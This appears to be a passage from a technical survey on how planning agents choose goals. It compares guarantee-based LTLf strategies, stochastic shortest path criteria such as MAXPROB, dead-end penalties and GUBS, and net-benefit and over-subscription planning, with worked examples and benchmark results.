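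A best-effort strategy for only one of these goals might not do this. A robot pursuing only φ₁ could clean Office D and stay there, while one pursuing only φ₂ could go to the lab first and get locked in with the office still dirty.

An adaptive strategy always exists, and adding tiers takes little extra computation. The method solves one problem for each goal and one for each pair of goals, so three tiers require six problems and ten tiers require 55. When the agent can't guarantee even the easiest goal, the strategy is less cautious and has the agent pursue the hardest goal that is still possible, although an easier one might be far more likely to succeed.

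### Adding a goal to those already held

The tiers are fixed in advance, but agents often receive new goals while working on old ones. In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) study how to test whether an agent can take on another goal. Suppose a robot has to visit room A and then room B, and while it is in room A someone asks it to water the plants every day. The new strategy must guarantee both goals, but it should count the visit to room A as done and require watering only from the time of the request.

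The software builds an automaton for each goal and moves the old goal's automaton forward through everything that has happened so far. It then combines the two automata and solves the resulting game. If the agent has a winning strategy from its current position, it can add the new goal and keep its guarantee for the old one. Otherwise the goals conflict, and the agent has to refuse the new goal or drop the old one.

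The method detects conflicts but doesn't resolve them. If all the goals matter equally, the agent might look for the largest set it can guarantee. That can require exponentially many tests, because the number of sets doubles with every added goal. Twenty goals have 1,048,576 subsets, and each test is a hard problem. Testing the goals in pairs isn't enough, since an agent might have the resources for any two of three goals but not for all three.

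The goal management system avoids this search by ranking the goals by priority. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of an agent that holds goals 1 to 4, in order of importance, and considers a new goal that would rank second. It first checks that it can guarantee the new goal together with goal 1, and would refuse the new goal if it couldn't. It then tries to add back the other goals in order. Goal 2 fits, goal 3 doesn't, and goal 4 does, so the agent drops goal 3. This takes four tests in total.

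The resulting set of goals isn't always the largest possible. If the top goal conflicts with each of two lesser goals that are compatible with each other, the agent keeps one goal when it could have kept two. A higher goal also outranks any number of lower ones, so a single new goal near the top can displace everything below it.

In *Incremental LTLf Synthesis*, De Giacomo and colleagues compared the speed of two versions of their software. One keeps the automata of old goals in memory, while the other works out what remains of each old goal and builds a new automaton from it every time. Each of the 37 test cases ran for up to an hour on a laptop, and the agent received a new goal at every step.

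| Test | Goals offered | Added, keeping automata | Added, rebuilding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping plants alive | 300 | 197 | 128 |
| Binary counter | 150 | 65 | 42 |
| Answering requests | 480 | 404 | 324 |
| Driving with flat tyres | 300 | 226 | 198 |
| Total | 1,230 | 892 | 692 |

In the simplest plant test, adding a goal took an average of 9 seconds with stored automata and 155 seconds without them. Neither version could add goals for nine- or ten-bit counters, because both ran out of time building the automaton for the counter itself. The doubly exponential worst case is rare in practice, according to the paper, but building automata is still the main bottleneck.

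All the goals in these tests had simple winning strategies, such as always watering the plants. When the software failed to add a goal, it was because it ran out of time or memory, not because the goals conflicted. The results show that an agent can often check a new goal quickly enough to be useful. They don't show how often realistic goals conflict, or whether agents that insist on guarantees end up with better goals.

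### Objections to requiring a guarantee

Most goals that people care about depend on things they can't control. Nobody has a winning strategy for getting a particular job or recovering from an illness, and even the robot can't guarantee its arch. Requiring a guaranteed strategy would rule out many of the goals that make planning worthwhile.

The rover example shows how strict the rule is. Under it, the rover can't choose the crater, which has a 50% chance of success, and couldn't choose it even at 99%, when the crater's net benefit would be 69.1 compared with 60 for the gravel bed. The rule also gives no reason to prefer the gravel bed to the outcrop, since the rover can guarantee reaching either. If the rover picks the more valuable of the two, it goes to the outcrop, for a net benefit of 20.

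A guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the model. In the tyre test, the driver can always fix a flat because spare tyres never run out in the model. If they could, there would be no guarantee. A modeller who includes everything that could go wrong will find few winning strategies, but if a real possibility is left out, a strategy that wins in the model may fail in practice. Since the model contains no probabilities, the modeller has to judge informally which possibilities are too improbable to include.

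Best-effort strategies don't solve the problem of choosing goals, because every goal has one. For the unreachable ridge, every history is losing, so no strategy is better than any other and whatever the rover does is a best effort. An agent that adopted every goal that has a best-effort strategy would therefore never refuse one. It could instead require a goal to be at least pending at the start, but a goal needs only a weak plan to meet that requirement. This test is much like the belief-based filter, with a proof in place of a belief, and it accepts a goal with a one-in-a-million chance of success as readily as one that is nearly certain to succeed.

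Defenders of the view can reply that tiers restore a choice, because the agent doesn't have to reject ambitious goals or treat them all alike. It commits to the hardest goal it can guarantee, keeps harder ones open, and takes them on if events later let it guarantee them. This works well for the cleaning robot, which always cleans Office D and also cleans the lab if the gates stay open. It would also suit the rover with enough charge for two trips, which could secure the gravel bed, its easier goal, before trying for the crater as well.

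The reply is weaker when the agent has to pursue the harder goal first. Suppose the rover has charge for two trips but room for only one sample, so only the first site it reaches counts. The easier goal is a sample from either site, and the harder one is a sample from the crater. An adaptive rover tries the crater first, because it can still fall back on the gravel bed. Half the time it succeeds and gains 70. Otherwise it loses 20 there and then gains 60 at the gravel bed, for a total of 40. The average is 55, which is less than the 60 from going straight to the gravel bed. The tiers show that a crater sample is better, but not that it is only slightly better or that a failed attempt loses 20.

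## The view that probability of success should be weighed against cost

On this view, an agent may adopt a goal without a guarantee of reaching it, provided that the chance of success justifies the cost of trying. "Feasible" here means reachable with some probability. Unlike a planner that looks for guarantees, the agent needs to know the probabilities, and it needs a rule for weighing them against cost. Researchers have proposed several rules, which differ on how much a small gain in probability is worth.

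### Why expected cost stops working

The usual model is the stochastic shortest path problem. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the cost C(s, a) of taking that action, and a set of goal states, where costs stop. The agent wants the policy with the lowest expected total cost. The lowest expected cost from a state s, written J(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

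J(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ]

The sum runs over every state s′ that the action might lead to. The equation means that the cost from the current state is the cost of the best next action plus the average cost from the state it leads to. A computer can solve it by starting with rough guesses for J and applying the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing much.

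The model assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, which rules out dead ends. Suppose a delivery robot may fall down a staircase, after which it can only spin its wheels forever at a cost of 1 per turn, so its total cost is infinite. Any policy that risks the fall then has an infinite expected cost, even if the chance of falling is only one in a thousand.

If the robot can avoid the stairs, it chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those certain to succeed. But if every route passes the stairs, every policy has an infinite expected cost, so a route with a 0.1% risk of falling ranks no higher than one with a 90% risk.

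### Putting probability first

One fix is to ignore cost and maximise the probability of reaching the goal, a criterion called MAXPROB. But two routes may be equally likely to succeed even though one costs far more. Kolobov and colleagues therefore have the agent choose, among the policies with the highest probability of success, the one with the lowest expected cost over successful runs. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

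Their example is a group of climbers planning an ascent of Everest. Every route carries some risk of death, and the climbers may regard the cost of dying as infinite. Every route then has infinite expected cost, so they can't use expected cost to choose between them. Under the lexicographic rule, the climbers take the route most likely to reach the summit and consider cost only to break ties.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposes the same rule and illustrates it with a small calculation. An action that costs 1 reaches the goal with probability 0.9. Otherwise it leads to a state where a second action, which also costs 1, reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the average cost of a successful run is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.95 ≈ 1.05. An alternative first action has the same outcomes but costs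 2, which raises the average to about 2.05 (the paper prints 1.85, a slip in the division). The rule selects the first action with the lower average cost.

The example has a third option, which succeeds only 5% of the time but gives the agent a reward of 1 at the start. Staying in the dead end has zero cost here, so expected costs are finite. An agent that minimised them would choose this option for the reward and usually fail.

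The weakness of the lexicographic rule, which puts probability first, is that no saving can make up for even a tiny loss of probability. Crispino, Freire and Delgado, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, describe someone at home at 11 a.m. who has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now gives a 0.999 chance of arriving on time, and leaving in two hours gives 0.998. The rule requires leaving now. Crispino adds in a 2023 master's thesis, *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, that a traveller who followed the rule would pay any taxi fare rather than take the bus if the taxi were even slightly more likely to arrive in time.

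The rule also takes the goal for granted, so it can help climbers choose a route to a summit but not decide whether to climb. It ranks staying at base camp last, because climbers who stay there have no chance of reaching the summit, even though staying is their safest option. Maximising the chance of reaching the summit minimises the chance of dying only if everyone who fails to reach it dies.

### A price for giving up

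For less drastic failures, Kolobov and colleagues assign a finite penalty, D, to missing the goal. In their example, someone has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly get them there in time, but it is enormously expensive. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the fan might miss a connection. Kolobov and colleagues say that missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the fan should take the airline. Strictly, D should be what the concert is worth to the fan, because the ticket money is gone either way. Later in the paper they come closer to this, describing the loss as the pleasure forgone.

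Suppose the evening is worth 300. If the airline costs 100 and has a 70% chance of arriving in time, its expected cost, including the possible loss of the evening, is 100 + 0.3 × 300 = 190. If the jet costs 5,000 and has a 99% chance, its expected cost is 5,003. Staying at home means losing the evening, which costs 300, so the airline is best. If the airline's chance were only 30%, its expected cost would be 310, and the fan should stay at home.

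In general, an attempt with probability of success p and expected cost c is worth making if c + (1 − p)D < D, which simplifies to c < pD. The price therefore acts as a test for adopting the goal in the first place. If D is the value of the site, the rover's crater passes, because 20 is less than 0.5 × 90. The outcrop and the gravel bed also pass, and the ridge fails. (Choosing among the sites that pass means comparing different goals, which is a further step.)

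Kolobov and colleagues show that the obvious way to include cost, adding a penalty D whenever the agent enters a dead end, can make a state from which the agent might still succeed count as worse than certain failure. Suppose D is 100 and the only action in some state costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which is higher than the penalty for a dead end. More generally, an action that costs ε(D + 1) and succeeds with probability ε gives an expected cost of D + ε. Raising D doesn't help, because an action with a slightly higher cost brings the problem back.

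Their solution is to let the agent give up anywhere. Whenever the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the agent pays D and stops, so the Bellman equation becomes:

J(s) = min{ D, minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′) ] }

Giving up is then one more action, which always ends the task and has cost D. This makes the problem an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem again, which the standard algorithms can solve with only small changes.

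The price D controls the probability of success only indirectly. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a second costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, the first has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the agent is indifferent between the two. If D is above 4, the agent chooses the second action. If D is between 2 and 4, it chooses the first, and if D is below 2, it gives up immediately.

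Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold, like the 4 in this example, above which the penalty leads to the same policies as the lexicographic rule. They tested both methods on 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500 was high enough in every case, and planning with it was at least ten times faster than applying the lexicographic rule directly. But the threshold differs between problems. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any fixed penalty D, there is a problem in which the agent prefers a policy that is less likely to succeed.

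They prove much the same about discounting, a common alternative that multiplies a cost t steps in the future by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. Discounting amounts to an implicit penalty for dead ends. A dead end that costs 1 per step has a total discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99, and this total counts for less the later the agent enters the dead end. Discounting also reduces the later costs of successful runs, which an explicit penalty does not.

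### A cap on failure

Because the link between D and the chance of failure is unclear, Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, caps the chance of failure directly and minimises cost within that cap. The paper tests this on a simulated robot with slightly random steering, which has to get around two obstacles without hitting them or the walls. Over 100,000 runs, the safest policies usually took a long detour and crashed about 10 times, and their successful runs cost about 19.3 on average. With a cap of 5%, the robot more often took a shorter, riskier passage, which lowered the average cost of successful runs to 16.1 but raised the number of crashes to about 3,000.

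The shorter route saves the robot about 3.2 per run but leads to a crash in an extra 3% of runs, so it is an improvement only if a crash costs less than roughly 108. Someone who knows what a crash costs could use that figure as D and wouldn't need a cap. A cap makes more sense when the limit is set externally, such as by a safety regulation, but a 5% cap allows a 4.9% risk and forbids a 5.1% risk however much money is at stake.

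### A bonus for success

Freire and Delgado begin with preferences between finished runs. They assume that any run that reaches the goal is better than any run that doesn't, regardless of cost, and that of two successful runs the cheaper is better. Their model, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), gives a run with total cost C the utility

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it doesn't.

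The function u measures how good or bad a cost is, and K is a bonus for success. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

The assumed preferences hold if u always falls as cost rises and stays between two limits, Umin and Umax, whose difference R = Umax − Umin is smaller than K. A successful run then scores more than Umin + R = Umax, the most a failed run can score.

Preferring every success to every failure doesn't commit the agent to putting probability first, because a policy is a gamble over many possible runs. But it does limit how much probability the agent will give up. Suppose policy A succeeds with probability P and policy B with a lower probability P′. Freire and Delgado prove that the agent can prefer B only if

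P′ / P > K / (R + K).

The proof compares the worst case for A with the best case for B. At worst, A has the lowest possible cost utility in every run, so its expected utility is at least Umin + KP. At best, B's successful runs score Umax + K. Its failed runs score Umin, because an agent in a dead end keeps paying forever. B's expected utility is therefore at most

P′(Umax + K) + (1 − P′)Umin = Umin + P′(R + K).

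If the agent prefers B, then P′(R + K) must be greater than KP, and rearranging this gives the bound.

Freire and Delgado apply it to a policy that succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another that succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. The lexicographic rule picks the first, adding 999 in cost for one percentage point. Under GUBS with R = 1, the agent can prefer the second only if 0.89/0.90 is greater than K/(1 + K), so any K above 89 guarantees the first. A smaller K permits the second, but the choice then depends on u. Suppose every successful run costs exactly the stated amount. If u(C) = e^(−0.1C), the agent switches to the second policy when K falls below about 80.5. If u(C) = e^(−0.001C), which falls more slowly, it switches at about 55.8.

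The guarantee doesn't depend on the costs, so any K above 89 would still secure the expensive policy if it cost 10,000 or a million. With a penalty D for giving up, D would have to exceed 99,900 to secure that policy at a cost of 1,000, and 999,900 at a cost of 10,000 (assuming that failed attempts cost as much as successful ones). As Crispino and colleagues point out, someone can therefore choose K without knowing the problem in advance. Setting K = αR/(1 − α) ensures that the agent never accepts less than a fraction α of the best available chance of success. For the airport, α = 0.998 gives K = 499 when R = 1. With this K, the traveller can leave in two hours if the delay is worth enough, but can never stay at home.

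The assumption behind GUBS is hard to accept for ordinary goals. It implies that the fan would rather spend their life savings on the jet and see the concert than miss it at no cost. A K smaller than R avoids this implication and still satisfies the bound. A very expensive success can then rank below a cheap failure.

GUBS is also a poor guide to whether to start. An agent that never starts never reaches the goal, so in this model it accumulates cost forever, as if it were in a dead end, and gets the lowest possible utility. Any attempt with some chance of success is better. A designer could add an action that ends the task and its costs, like incurring D, but this would weaken the bound. A failed run could then score as much as Umax, and the same argument would prove only that P − P′ must be less than R/K.

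### Crossing the river

Freire and Delgado tested the rules on a simulated river crossing. The river is a grid 5 columns wide and 100 rows long, with a bank on each side, a waterfall at row 1 and a bridge at row 100. The agent starts on one bank, at row 2, and must reach row 1 of the opposite bank. Each move costs 1. Moves on land and on the bridge always work, but in the water the current carries the agent one row towards the waterfall with probability P, which was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The waterfall is a dead end. Crossing by the bridge takes 201 moves and always succeeds. If the agent swims instead, walking farther upstream first makes the trip safer but longer.

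Under both probability-first rules, the agent takes the bridge whatever the current. For GUBS, Freire and Delgado used u(C) = e^(−0.1C), which has a range of 1, and varied K from 0 to 30. With K = 1, the agent's chance of success was above 0.96 for all three currents, far higher than the bound requires, since it rules out only policies with a chance below one half. As K increased, the agent walked farther before swimming, but it chose the bridge only when the current was strongest. In the weaker currents, it could get very close to certain success without walking that far.

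They also varied D from 1 to 10,000 and γ from 0.75 to 0.999999999. In the two weaker currents, all three methods offered similar combinations of cost and probability. In the strongest, GUBS had a lower chance of success than the other two for the same average cost, although the gap narrowed when u fell more slowly. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged GUBS because it used average cost, which a GUBS agent doesn't minimise. On this evidence, the case for GUBS is that K is easier to set in advance than D or γ, since it didn't find better routes.

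Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, repeated the test with a 1% chance of slipping into the water while walking along the bank, so that no route was certain. They compared GUBS, with K = 1, to a rule that puts probability first:

| River | Rule | Chance of success | Average cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 rows | Probability first | 0.921 | 47.8 |
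| 50 rows | GUBS | 0.917 | 38.7 |
| 100 rows | Probability first | 0.961 | 94.0 |
| 100 rows | GUBS | 0.959 | 61.6 |

On the longer river, the GUBS agent's probability of success was 0.2 percentage points lower than on the probability-first route, but it used about a third fewer moves. On these rounded figures, the probability-first route is worthwhile only for someone willing to make at least about 16,000 extra moves to avoid one failure.

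### Remembering what the agent has spent

An agent with a penalty for giving up can choose its best action from its current state alone, but a GUBS agent must also consider the costs it has already incurred. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, explain why with an agent whose utility for a total cost c is −√c. It can either incur a cost of 0.48 or take an even chance of incurring 0.10 or 1.00. If it has already incurred 0.10, the sure option brings its total to 0.58, for a utility of −0.76, and the gamble has an expected utility of −0.75, so it gambles. If it has already incurred 1.00, the sure option has a utility of −1.22 and the gamble −1.23, so it takes the sure option.

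Koenig and Simmons note that only linear and exponential utility functions keep an agent's past spending from affecting its later choices. Under GUBS, past spending affects them even when u is exponential, because it shrinks the part of the utility that depends on cost and leaves the bonus K unchanged. The more the agent has spent, the less weight it gives to further cost. Suppose u(C) = e^(−0.1C) and K = 1, and the agent can either succeed for certain at a further cost of 20 or have a 90% chance of success at a further cost of 5. At the start it takes the 90% chance, but once it has spent more than about 14, it chooses the certain option.

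The agent is following a consistent preference over total costs, in which the thirtieth unit matters less than the first, even though its behaviour looks like the mistake of spending more on a project because one has already spent so much. Someone for whom every unit matters equally, such as a company spending small amounts of money, shouldn't use that preference.

Remembering past costs makes planning harder, since the policy needs an action for every combination of state and accumulated cost. For exponential utilities, Freire and colleagues proved that above a certain accumulated cost, the best policy puts probability of success first and no longer depends on past costs, which makes an exact solution possible. On the 100-row river, that threshold was 123. They also found that the agent did almost as well when it could change its policy at only five well-chosen levels of accumulated cost.

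Later algorithms reduce the work in other ways. Crispino developed an exact method that uses estimates of the remaining cost and probability to decide which states to examine. It can be faster when the estimates are good or the problem is very large. Crispino and colleagues then tried planning during the task, simulating 100 continuations before each move. The agent's chance of success was close to the best possible in a driving problem with flat tyres, but not in the river problem or a similar navigation problem. GUBS also works with Q-learning, in which an agent doesn't know the probabilities in advance and estimates the value of its actions by trial and error. On small grids, the learned policies were about as likely to succeed as the planned ones, though with a large K the agent sometimes went round in circles, which added to its costs.

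### Attitudes to risk

An agent that minimises expected cost, as in the rover's original calculation, is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed cost to a gamble with the same average cost, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. Koenig and Simmons describe a robot race in which taking risks makes sense. Only first place counts and the robot's rivals may be slightly faster, so it should try a plan that is slower on average but occasionally very fast.

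The function Freire and Delgado used for the river, e^(−0.1C), is risk-seeking, but they describe it as risk-averse and use this to explain the weaker results in the strongest current. A certain cost of 10 has a utility of 0.37, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has an expected utility of 0.57. Freire and colleagues correctly call the same function risk-prone in their 2019 paper.

Changing the function u can't entirely remove this tendency. To guarantee that success always beats failure, u must keep falling as costs grow but stay above a lower limit, so it eventually flattens out. Where it flattens, a further loss matters less to the agent than a saving of the same size, so gambles over cost become attractive. A GUBS agent with this guarantee therefore can't be risk-averse at every level of cost. That is a drawback for a robot with a limited battery, which should become more careful as its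 charge runs down.

### Who sets the numbers

Kolobov and colleagues say they know of no principled way to choose a D large enough to reproduce the lexicographic rule, though it is usually easy to guess one by looking at the problem. If D is instead used to decide whether a goal is worth pursuing, it is the highest cost the agent would accept for certain success.

GUBS requires K and u, and Freire and colleagues say that both must come from the agent's user. Koenig and Simmons describe a standard way to find u. The user compares a guaranteed cost with a gamble between the best and worst possible costs, and says what chance of the best cost would make the two equally attractive. Repeating this for other guaranteed costs gives the rest of u. For K, the user can say what fraction of the best available chance of success they would insist on, however large the saving. If the answer is 95%, K should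 be 19 times the range of u.

People may find it easier to say what they would pay for certain success, at least for something like a concert. But they have to answer again for each new goal, since we can't infer what someone would pay to catch a flight from what they would pay to see a concert. K and u can stay the same across goals, but only if the user would trade cost against probability in the same way for each.

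## The view that goals should be ranked by net benefit

A penalty for failure or a bonus for success helps an agent decide how to pursue one goal, but an agent with several possible goals also has to compare them. On this view, it should rank them by net benefit (expected value minus expected cost), as in the last column of the rover's table. This ranking already accounts for feasibility because it weights each goal's value by the agent's chance of reaching it, so a goal the agent can't reach adds no value.

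### Goals as a kind of preference

A goal that only separates success from failure has no net benefit by itself. In *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, Wellman and Doyle (1991) treat goals as rough summaries of an agent's preferences. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Some outcomes with bananas are worse than some without, because the monkey may take too long to get them, get only a few, or slip on a peel. A monkey that considers only whether it has bananas may therefore do badly, but an observer judging it by that goal alone would find nothing wrong.

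Their definition compares outcomes that differ only in whether the goal is satisfied. Write (γ, β) for an outcome in which γ is true and everything else is as β describes. Then γ is a goal if, for every β that is possible both with and without γ,

(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β)

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". Having bananas is a goal for the monkey if bananas never leave it worse off, other things being equal.

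Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving a goal need not raise an agent's expected utility, since it may have bad side effects. Goals alone also leave most outcomes unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal the other does and the two are otherwise identical. But if each satisfies a goal that the other doesn't, the agent can't rank them without knowing how much it cares about each goal. A near miss also counts the same as any other failure.

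### Partial success and deadlines

Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, add the missing quantities. In earlier work, they had shown that maximising the probability of success always agrees with maximising expected utility only if every success is equally good and every failure equally bad. Suppose instead that a success can be worth 60 or 100 and a failure is worth 0. A plan with a 90% chance of the lesser success has an expected utility of 54, and a plan with an 80% chance of the greater one has an expected utility of 80, so the second plan is better even though it is less likely to succeed.

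Their own model gives each goal a score, UG, for how fully the agent achieves it. Another score, UR, covers the use of time, fuel, money and other resources. In the simplest case, the utility of an outcome c is

U(c) = k₁UG₁(c) + … + kₙUGₙ(c) + kᵣUR(c)

The weights k set the exchange rates. Suppose a delivery has a weight of 0.6 and fuel a weight of 0.4, with both scores running from 0 to 1. Lowering the delivery score by 0.1 costs the agent 0.06, so it is worth doing if it raises the fuel score by more than 0.15. (GUBS is a model of this kind with a single all-or-nothing goal.)

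A score need not rise smoothly. In one of Haddawy and Hanks's examples, delivering three tons of rocks is better than delivering two, but anything less than two tons is useless. In another, a warehouse wants up to ten tons of tomatoes an hour from 8 a.m. onwards. Deliveries are equally valuable until noon and then lose value steadily until midnight. The paper gives each hour from 8 a.m. to noon a weight of 1/10, and each later hour a weight of (17 − i)/156, where i is the number of hours after 8 a.m. A full delivery adds 0.1 to the score at noon, about 0.077 at 1 p.m. and about 0.006 at midnight. An agent that delivers an hour late therefore loses about a quarter of the value, whereas with an all-or-nothing deadline it would lose all of it.

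Adding up scores makes sense only if the value of achieving one goal doesn't depend on whether the agent achieves the others. If a truck needs both fuel and a load by 7 a.m., a full tank is worth little without the load. Haddawy and Hanks treat fuel and load as parts of a single goal. Keeping the truck clean and getting it to the depot can be separate goals, even if the only road there is muddy. The mud makes it hard to achieve both, but each is still worth something without the other.

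### Goals that share a cost

The costs of two goals may not be additive, even when their values are. Suppose a surveyor could take samples from two springs in the same remote valley. Travelling there and back costs 50, and sampling each spring costs another 10. A sample from the upper spring is worth 45, and one from the lower spring is worth 40.

| Springs visited | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
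| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | 45 | 60 | −15 |
| Lower | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Both | 85 | 70 | 15 |

The two springs are poor goals when scored separately but a good goal together, because the surveyor makes the journey only once. An agent should therefore rank sets of goals by the total value of each set minus the cost of the cheapest plan that achieves all of it. Van den Briel et al. (2004), in *Effective Approaches for Partial Satisfaction (Over-Subscription) Planning*, named this the net-benefit problem and built three planners for it. One used integer programming, a general method for finding the best whole-number solution under linear constraints. The other two searched with rules of thumb and found plans of comparable quality with a small fraction of the computation.

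In over-subscription planning, a closely related problem, the agent has a fixed budget and looks for the most valuable set of goals it can achieve within it, so value and cost needn't be in the same units. Smith's *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* describes space telescopes that receive far more requests for observations than they can carry out. Planning within a budget can lead to a different choice from ranking by net benefit. With 60 units of charge and one trip, the rover would go to the outcrop, because leftover charge has no value, whereas net benefit favours the gravel bed.

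Smith, who worked at NASA, shows how estimating the energy for each task separately misleads a planner. A Mars rover has eight units of energy and three possible tasks: collecting a sample at one rock, taking an image there, and taking an image at another rock close by. Done separately, these tasks need 7, 5 and 5 units. Any two add up to more than eight, so the rover appears able to do only one. But each estimate includes four units for the drive from the start, which the rover needs to make only once. After that drive, the sample takes 3 units and the first image takes 1, for a total of 8. The rover could instead take the first image and then use 3 units to drive to the second rock and photograph it, which also comes to 8.

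Smith treats goal selection as an orienteering problem, in which a traveller with limited fuel collects prizes from towns on a road network. The solution to this problem suggests which goals to pursue and in what order, and a planner then works out the details. In preliminary tests on simulated fields of 10 to 100 rocks, this method collected about 10% to 30% more value on average than a greedy one. The advantage was largest when the rocks were widely scattered, and small when goals were dense or resources plentiful. The software could handle only one kind of resource use shared between goals, such as travel to a location, but there are others. For example, an instrument that takes a lot of energy to warm up may be worth using only if it can be used at several sites.

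### Turning optional goals into compulsory ones

When there are many optional goals, a planner can't work out the cost of every possible set of them. Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, show that it doesn't have to choose a set first. They replace each optional goal with a compulsory one, which the agent settles after finishing its other actions. The agent "collects" the optional goal at no cost if it has achieved it, and otherwise "forgoes" it at a cost equal to the goal's value. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total cost. The cost of forgoing a goal resembles Kolobov and colleagues' penalty for giving up, but is set separately for each goal.

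For the surveyor, staying at home means forgoing both springs, which costs 45 + 40 = 85. Visiting only the upper spring costs 60 + 40 = 100, and visiting only the lower one costs 60 + 45 = 105. Visiting both costs 70, so it is the cheapest plan, as it should be. In general, for any plan π,

translated cost = cost of π + value of the goals π misses
= cost of π + value of all goals − value of the goals π achieves
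= value of all goals − net benefit of π

Because the total value of all goals is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest translated cost always has the highest net benefit.

Keyder and Geffner tested the translation on problems from planning competitions. Of 180 problems, the best planner designed for net benefit solved 71 optimally, and the best ordinary planner solved 78 of the translated versions. Among planners that don't guarantee an optimal plan, LAMA, an ordinary planner, found the best plan or tied for it in 97 of 110 problems by the paper's table (98 by its text), against 34 for the best specialised planner. An earlier comparison by other researchers had favoured a specialised planner. Keyder and Geffner attributed this to poor cost estimates, which led the ordinary planner to forgo every goal, and to a version of the translation that made the search needlessly large.

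The translation can also attach a value to a combination of facts, or a penalty to a combination the agent should avoid. For example, a planner could value a truck that has both fuel and a load without valuing either by itself. But the translation assumes that each action has only one outcome, so a planner could use it to compare the rover's outcrop with its gravel bed, but not to account for the crater's 50% chance of success.

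### Dropping goals when the budget shrinks

Sometimes an agent has already made a plan when it learns that its budget won't cover every step. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, consider cases where making a new plan is impractical. For instance, spacecraft operators may prefer skipping some tasks in a command sequence they have already checked to sending an unchecked one. The problem is to delete steps so that the remaining ones still work in their original order, fit the new budget and achieve the most valuable goals possible.

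They prove that even this restricted problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The proof uses the problem of finding numbers that add up to a given total. For example, the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9 can each stand for a goal whose value and cost both equal that number. An agent with a budget of 14 can then obtain a value of 14 only by finding the numbers that add up to 14, which are 5 and 9. Each goal here takes a single action that doesn't affect the others, so choosing goals can be hard even when planning for them is trivial.

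Del Toro and colleagues tested their method on 266 planning problems, cutting the budget to 25%, 50% or 75% of the original plan's cost. Their best version, which uses integer programming, found the optimal reduction in every case within 30 minutes, even for plans of up to 3,537 actions. A leading over-subscription planner solved 169, 156 and 154 of the same problems at the three budgets. However, the optimal reduction is only the best plan that can be made by deleting actions from the original, and a new plan might keep more of the goals by using a cheaper route.

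Other recent work is on explaining to users why an agent can't achieve everything they asked for. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), which uses language models to present such explanations, relies on two definitions. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that the agent can't achieve together, although it could if it dropped any one of them. A minimal correction set is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. Suppose goal A conflicts with both B and C, but B and C are compatible. The minimal unsolvable subsets are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal correction sets are {A} and {B, C}.

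The definitions identify the options but don't rank them. If A is worth 50 and B and C are worth 30 each, B and C together are worth 10 more than A. An agent that maximises net benefit would keep B and C unless they cost over 10 more to achieve than A. De Giacomo and colleagues' priority rule would keep A if it ranked first, whatever B and C were worth together. *Counting and Reasoning with Plans* (2025) describes how to find the largest achievable set of optional goals by repeatedly querying the space of possible plans, but the largest set isn't always the most valuable.

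### Accepting a near-equivalent

An agent that prefers state A to state B should still adopt B as its goal if the saving is greater than the loss of value:

V(A) − V(B) < C(A) − C(B)

Here V is expected value and C is expected cost. The rover gives up 5 in V and saves 45 in C by going to the gravel bed instead of the outcrop.

Percentages are a poor guide to this choice. The gravel bed is about 94% as valuable as the outcrop. If both values were a hundred times larger and the costs stayed the same, that percentage would not change, but the rover would be giving up 500 in value to save 45 in cost. The ratio of value to cost can also mislead. A goal worth 10 that costs 1 has a ratio of 10, while a goal worth 100 that costs 40 has a ratio of 2.5. Their net benefits are 9 and 60, so an agent that can pursue only one should choose the second. The ratio is more useful when the agent can pursue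 many goals with a limited resource, such as time.

The agent can make these comparisons only if it knows that B exists, and looking for alternatives takes effort. The economist Herbert Simon made this a central objection to theories in which people choose the best of all their options. He proposed that people satisfice instead. As Wellman and Doyle describe the theory, a goal is a threshold, or "aspiration level", and the agent examines options until one meets it.

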